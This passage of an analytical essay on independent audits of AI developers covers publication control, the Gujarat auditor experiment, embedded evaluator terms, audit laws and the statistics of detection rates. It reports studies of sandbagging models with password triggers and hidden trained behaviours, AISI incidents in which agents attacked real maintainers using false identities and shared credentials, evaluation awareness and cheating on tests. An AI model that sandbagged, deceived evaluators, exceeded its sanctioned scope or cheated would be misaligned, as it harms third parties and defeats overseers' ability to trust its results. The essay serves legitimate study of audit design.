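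Control over publication distorts the public record even when the audit is sound. Suppose four of ten audits find a serious fault and developers block two of those four reports. The public then sees eight reports, two of which describe a serious fault, and would estimate the rate at 25% when it is 40%. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran on a released model, but needed approval to publish results from tests before release. OpenAI also had the final say over its system cards, the reports it issues with new models.

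Some review by the developer is useful because it can correct factual errors and remove information that would help an attacker. Redactions mislead less if readers know how much they matter. METR states at the start of its Frontier Risk Report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR could not give this assurance when it tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents with Redwood Research between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of the findings, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions independently. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

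### The experiment in Gujarat

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that such terms matter. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

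Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements for what they were paid.

The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for the new system, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

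Late in the second year, the colleges made back-checks at plants under both systems. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in the air, but the figure in the back-checks was 59%. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors had evidently invented many readings, making them low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

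The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Part of the difference is due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

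Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced it as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

AI audits lack almost every feature of Gujarat's new system. No outside body assigns auditors to developers. METR's policy on fees removes one of the incentives that central payment removed in Gujarat, but the developer still decides whether to give METR access. Nobody rechecks a random sample of an AI auditor's work or pays auditors according to their accuracy. The closest proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with official backing that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

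Back-checks would be difficult to copy for AI audits. An auditor who falsified readings at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, would have an 89% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an auditor who examined two AI developers a year and falsified both results would have a 36% chance, so a regulator would have to repeat a much larger share of the audits to match the 89%. The colleges in Gujarat could also sample the same chimney again and compare the two readings, whereas two competent AI auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

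The plants also risked harsher consequences from an honest report than an AI developer does. The regulator had ordered electricity or water cut off at about 10% of them at least once in the year before the study. A developer that gets a bad report from METR faces mainly embarrassment, so more truthful audits might change its behaviour less.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The 80% figure probably does not transfer to AI, because many of Gujarat's auditors sold cheap paperwork, while METR depends on its reputation and has publicly disagreed with the companies it assesses. But the experiment shows that the same auditor can report differently when someone other than the audited company chooses, pays and checks them.

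### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much closer access. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for an extended period, would have access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would follow, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

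Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. A critical report could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. NPR found that the companies did not mention the potential conflict in their press releases.

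Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled on standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. For now, Accenture has been promised wider access than METR usually gets, but it is much less financially independent than METR.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of its programme: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each assessor's task, and thezvi quotes many of the terms. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

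| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, for four months, assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; possibly also a broader test of monitoring | Covers one training run; the two sides have not agreed the scope of the monitoring test |
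| Transluce | Spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer test of monitoring. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

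METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment.

The programme is not designed to assess governance. thezvi observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest it comes is a second engagement with Transluce, which both sides intend for early 2027 and which would last about eight weeks. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions. If Transluce could compare those decisions with the advice of OpenAI's staff, it might learn whether the Safety and Security Committee affects what is released.

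### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Many AI safety researchers objected that the November terms fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team.

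OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work there, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking OpenAI's safety claims.

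OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some of the limits. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to CNA. To reduce that risk in the summer test of monitoring, OpenAI accompanied the evaluators and required them to use its own devices, which never left the building. These precautions protect secrets without preventing an evaluator from hearing a complaint. Approving each interview also protects secrets, but the company then learns who is talking, so an employee with something damaging to report may keep quiet.

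### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees had another reason for caution by then. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post, in which he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied doing.

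OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that, but Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company was not more specific.

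Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could make audits less informative. Colleagues who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe, so they will probably say less in all of them. The three researchers warned of this in an open letter to OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing precise rules on what employees may tell an assessor. After the November announcement, all three described the new terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

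### The White House Accord and the audit laws

The embedded programmes are voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. A company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

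At about the same time, NPR reported that no law required third-party evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 appears to be the closest to an exception, since it provides for independent audits of large frontier developers. But if NPR is right, no such requirement was in force when the companies signed the accord. The value of an Illinois audit would depend on the terms discussed above, especially who selects the auditor and whether the auditor can demand records the developer would rather withhold.

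New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's SB 53, which relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports and does not require an independent audit. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its catastrophic risk assessments, but it could comply by reporting that none did.

California's two audit bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt more with the auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state from 2027 and meet independence requirements. As drafted then, neither bill required developers to commission an audit. SB 813 might have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier, as Gujarat's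 plants did, unless the state policed the certifiers closely.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a requirement. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none. The code covers evaluations of models, not audits of whole companies, and the developer chooses the evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. These differences in coverage and timing may eventually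 help researchers study what audits achieve.

Public authorities can also obtain records without the developer's agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of AI developers, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its four assessors. ITPro reports that he accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case gets that far, the state can ask the court to compel documents and sworn testimony, which may show what OpenAI's managers and its Safety and Security Committee knew before and during the Hugging Face attack.

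## What audit findings and adversarial tests prove

An audit report that lists no serious fault cannot by itself show that the developer has none, because even an auditor under no pressure from the developer can miss one. A confirmed failure leaves much less doubt. If a tester persuades a model to help with a dangerous pathogen, and a biologist confirms that the help would work, the safeguards have a fault, even if the model refused many similar requests.

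### The value of a clean result

How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on its detection rate, which is the probability that it finds a fault that exists. Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers (20%) have a serious fault, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. With a detection rate of 50%, the auditor catches 100 of the faulty developers and passes the remaining 900 developers, of which 100 (about 11%) have a serious fault. With a detection rate of 10%, 180 of the 980 developers that pass are faulty (about 18%). With a rate of 90%, 20 of the 820 that pass are faulty (about 2%). In general, if the chance of a fault was *p* before the audit and the detection rate is *d*, the chance after a clean result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

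A clean audit with a 10% detection rate is therefore almost worthless as evidence, although its report may read exactly like one from an audit with a 90% rate. A second audit helps if it would catch different faults. Two independent clean audits with detection rates of 50% would lower the 20% to about 6%. But two teams that use the same methods and rely on the same statements from the company tend to miss the same things.

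Real auditors also raise false alarms. If the auditor with the 50% detection rate wrongly flagged 10% of the 800 sound developers, only 100 of its 180 flags (56%) would be correct. Someone therefore has to confirm a reported failure, by reproducing it or tracing its cause, before it counts as proof.

Unequal detection rates can also make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose two developers have ten faults each, and one gives auditors enough access to find nine while the other lets them find only one. The more open developer then has nine times as many published faults. So a trust or safety committee that insisted on deep audits could make its own company look more dangerous.

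### Measuring detection rates with planted faults

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know which faults are present, so they plant some and ask other people to find them. Marks and colleagues ran such a game, with blind auditing, in 2025. Later that year, Taylor, Black and colleagues used a similar game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to study sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during an evaluation. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

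A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team of the same size then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could prompt the models and examine their internal activity, but could not retrain them. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger, missing the other and flagging all three sound models. Only 25% of the flagged models were sandbagging, compared with 40% of all the models, so a flagged model was less likely to be sandbagging than one picked at random.

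In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. However, retraining sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. The team ended with two correct classifications out of five. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. They add that models deliberately trained to deceive may be harder to catch than models with accidental faults.

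Researchers can collect much larger samples if an AI does the auditing. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

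The rates behind these averages varied widely by fault. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The rates also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent with the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when they had trained the model on documents describing the behaviour. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared when they had instead used example conversations and the stronger of two methods to suppress confessions. The auditor of a real model does not know how a fault arose, so cannot tell which of these rates applies.

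Deeper access did not reliably help the agent either. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity performed worse overall than the best tools that worked from outside, and one meant to steer the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. Brundage and colleagues reasonably tie their higher assurance levels partly to deeper access, but *AuditBench* suggests that access raises the detection rate only if the auditor knows how to use it.

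Anthropic has tested its own auditing methods in the same way. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test of the methods Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two sound ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. A method that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

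The table applies some of these rates to the earlier example, where the chance of a serious fault before the audit was 20%. It assumes that there are no false alarms and that the planted faults are as easy to find as real ones.

| Exercise | Share of planted faults found | Chance of a serious fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, with the honesty tool | 22.3% | 16% |
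| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | 35.5% | 14% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% | 10% |
| Anthropic's auditing agent | 70% | 7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool on the easiest models | 86.6% | 3% |

Both assumptions are generous. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the exercise could not measure false alarms. The agent also knew there was something to find.

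The researchers planted all these faults in models and none in a company's decision-making. With its board's consent, a developer could put a forged committee approval among its release records to see whether the auditor notices, or have an employee raise an invented safety concern to see whether the auditor can find out what happened to it. Without exercises like these, any estimate of how often governance audits detect faults is a guess.

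### Attack success rate and expert time

Adversarial testers often measure a safeguard's strength by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model or system to do something the safeguard should prevent. They may also report how long an expert has to work to find a successful attack.

AISI has tracked progress by measuring how long its expert testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release of December 2025, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The testers could still bypass every system they examined.

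That improvement probably stops many casual misusers, but it is less of an obstacle to a determined group, which needs to find a jailbreak only once and can then share it. The time experts need to find one can also fall abruptly when somebody automates the work. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The several hours measured for finding a jailbreak by hand are a poor guide to how long an attacker with such a program would need.

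Success rates also depend on the tester's skill. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. If they had stopped after the initial analysis, they would have reported the flaws in the same product as harmless.

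The result of an adversarial test depends on the time and money allowed as much as on the model's skill. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded 12 failures.

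The typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, also succeeded in every run it completed, but its typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI treats such results as a minimum because models might do better with improved software around them, a larger budget or a human partner.

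In other respects, the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test proved that these models, without safeguards, could break into this network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

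Now take a safeguard that withstands 1,000 attacks. If each attempt had an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3% per attempt. A quick approximation for any number of attempts without a success is three divided by that number. (The same arithmetic gives a far weaker bound for catastrophes, because there are so few company-years to count.)

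Even at a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.3% bound assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers tried 50 wordings of each of 20 ideas, and the wording made no difference, they would have learned about as much as from 20 attempts, which would rule out only rates above about 14%.

Most importantly, the bound covers only the kind of attack the testers tried. A thousand failed attempts to talk a model out of its rules put no upper bound on the success rate of other attacks, such as stealing an employee's password or using a new automated method like AISI's. Stress tests of companies' internal monitoring have the same limitation.

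### The UK institute's tests of rival models

Few outside tests put models from different developers through the same task. AISI ran one in July 2026, and its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI had not sanctioned this, but it made the results more informative. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. It created false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

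AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals are misleading by themselves because AISI did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and only 35 with Sol. Both of Sol's actions happened in a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 Sol runs (3%).

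A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if all the runs were independent and the models equally prone to such behaviour. The runs were not independent, so the evidence that Mythos 5 behaved worse than Sol is weaker than 43 and 35 separate trials would suggest. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its account credentials for other agents to use, and later agents found and used what it had left. In the single Sol run, according to OpenAI, Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

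The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined, or about nine runs each. A model as prone to such actions as Mythos 5 appeared to be would take none in nine runs about 12% of the time, so nine clean runs do not establish that a model was safer than Mythos 5.

AISI's own choices also contributed. It had given the agents open internet access without forbidding them to use it against outsiders, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents that had everything they needed also went beyond that scope.

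In September 2026, AISI reported results from a simulated version of the supply-chain problem, with no connection to live systems and with the classifiers again switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. The test compares successive OpenAI models, so it cannot show how OpenAI ranks against its rivals.

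A single percentage also leaves out behaviour that may matter. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This behaviour could be a step towards proper conduct or a search for an excuse, but a completed attack counts the same either way.

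In OpenAI's own tests, the two newest models ranked in the opposite order. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found roughly half as many cases of the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. Both organisations could be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary programming work and worse on a hard hacking problem with the filters off. The two organisations' tests therefore support different conclusions about whether OpenAI's models are becoming safer.

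### Why a model's score is not a score for its maker's governance

The figures for Mythos 5 would not be evidence against Anthropic's trust even if the comparison with Sol were sound. OpenAI has a guardian body too, so the comparison could at most be between two kinds of guardian.

OpenAI had the same foundation, with the same formal powers, when it released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, yet these models completed simulated attacks in 0%, 6.3% and 29.2% of runs. Something other than the governance structure must account for most of that variation, and growing ability is an obvious candidate. A model completes a supply-chain attack only if it is both willing and able to, so even if all three models had been equally willing, the most skilful one would have had the worst score. A developer with excellent governance and a very capable model could therefore do worse on this test than a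 careless developer whose model is bad at hacking.

Testers who switch off a model's safeguards remove much of what governance is supposed to influence, such as filters and limits on who can use the model. Access to Mythos 5 was restricted, and the public could not obtain it in the form AISI tested. AISI's 21% figure does not reflect that restriction.

AISI's experience suggests another reason for caution, since containment can fail even without a profit motive. AISI is a government institute with no investors to satisfy, but it left the internet open during an evaluation without monitoring designed for that evaluation. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider this risk as models improved. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar containment failures during their own evaluations that year.

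A test result can still help researchers study governance if they can find out whether managers saw it before the release, and if someone later repeats the test on the complete system under the same conditions. Any change in the results would then reflect the company's response, but researchers would need further evidence to show that a guardian body caused it.

### When a model recognises or cheats a test

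All these measurements depend on a model behaving during a test much as it would elsewhere. A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching.

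Test environments are hard to disguise. In April 2026, AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, an open-source agent in one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating the agent and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

The detection-rate calculation shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could weaken an audit. Suppose an audit would find a certain serious fault half the time if the model suspected nothing, but the model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of them. The audit's detection rate for that fault is then 10%. If the chance of the fault was 20% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 18%, but an auditor who still assumes a 50% detection rate would believe it had fallen to 11%.

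This may be one reason why Astra's improvement over Sol varies so much between tests. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that in a honeypot, a test that deliberately tempts the model, Sol misbehaved 55.4% of the time and Astra 0%. In more realistic work settings, Astra was only two or three times better. The post argues that OpenAI had trained away particular failures without fixing the underlying problem, and that other explanations are hard to find. But a model that was simply better at spotting artificial temptations would produce much the same pattern. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests.

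Awareness can also make a model behave worse, if it mistakes real people for characters in an exercise. According to iTnews, the Mythos 5 agent that targeted the open-source project reasoned that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". It still seems to have concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) argues against dismissing the attack as a misunderstanding. The researchers recreated the evaluation in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

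Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that concludes real people are imaginary is dangerous whether or not the belief is sincere. But the recommendation helps only with failures that evaluators observe, and doesn't make good behaviour in a recognisable test more reassuring.

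Evaluators try to make tests more like real use so that clean results are more informative. OpenAI based its simulation on tasks that its staff had given to models. AISI used information from earlier incidents to design the supply-chain test, and thinks others could apply this method on a much larger scale. A test built from a past incident is well suited to finding the same kind of failure again, but Help Net Security reports that AISI considers finding new kinds of failure an unsolved problem.

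Evaluators still consider testing useful despite these difficulties. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which OpenAI has since engaged as an assessor, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence available about the safety of models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make results informative beyond the test setting, but he thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to further a very long-term goal. Even if he is right, models could still cheat often for other reasons.

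Cheating is a separate threat to validity because it can distort a score even if the model does not detect the test. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Evaluators must decide how to score the tasks on which a model cheated. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator excludes those tasks.

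The lowest figure includes only tasks the model demonstrably solved legitimately, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have found an honest solution if it had kept trying. The highest figure may be more relevant to someone worried about hacking, because a real attacker does not care whether a shortcut breaks the rules. The middle figure depends on the remaining tasks being representative, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly on the hardest ones.

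This problem affects GPT-5.6 Sol in particular, because the internal incidents that OpenAI shared with METR before the model's June evaluation included cheating. A published score for such a model is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states how often the model cheated and how the score treats those attempts. The cheating is also a finding in its own right, because a model that cheats on 20 of 100 tasks has broken the rules 20 times to finish a job. That may matter more for safety than whether its capability score is 50% or 70%.

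## Why catastrophes are too rare to compare companies by

No known event caused by a developer's AI meets the definition of a catastrophic failure, so the count is zero under every governance structure. The count therefore can't show whether developers with guardian bodies cause fewer catastrophes per company-year than other developers. That comparison would directly measure the outcome guardian bodies are supposed to prevent, and it would avoid the arguments about how to score a test.

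### What a clean record rules out

Suppose every developer causes catastrophes at the same constant rate, λ per company-year, and the catastrophes are independent of each other. The probability of seeing none in *n* company-years is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn = 3.0. If none have occurred, the 95% upper limit on λ is therefore about 3/*n*, the same formula as for the safeguard that withstood 1,000 attacks.

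Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have operated for roughly 20 company-years since late 2022 (five companies for four years) without a catastrophe. That record is compatible with a rate of up to 15% per company-year. At that rate we would expect three catastrophes, but there would still be a 5% chance of none. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years for five companies.

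Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. The guidance paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For only 20 company-years, treating each as a single trial gives a slightly lower limit of 14%. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. Twenty company-years without a catastrophe give an upper limit of about 3.5% at 50% confidence and 23% at 99%.

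The same record is compatible with a rate of one in a million, so the limit is not an estimate of the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug companies can make a side effect look more common than it is when they use the rule to assign it a frequency.

A record also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Everyone would notice 50 deaths from a new pathogen, but investigators might never learn that an AI model had helped to make it. If they could trace only half of all catastrophes to a developer, the upper limit would double to 30%.

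### Comparing two governance structures

Now suppose that developers without a guardian body have a true rate of 1% per company-year and that a guardian body halves it to 0.5%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. (At that level, two equally safe groups would look different one time in 20.) The standard approximation for the company-years needed in each group is

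n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the formula gives about 4,700 company-years in each group. By then the researcher would expect 47 catastrophes in one group and about 24 in the other.

| Yearly rate without a guardian body | Yearly rate with one | Company-years needed in each group |
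|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,100 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.0576% | 0.0528% | 3.8 million |

The last row uses the first section's invented example of postponed releases, where the risk fell by about 8%. The second row is only a rough guide, because the safer group would have about one catastrophe, too few for the approximation to work well.

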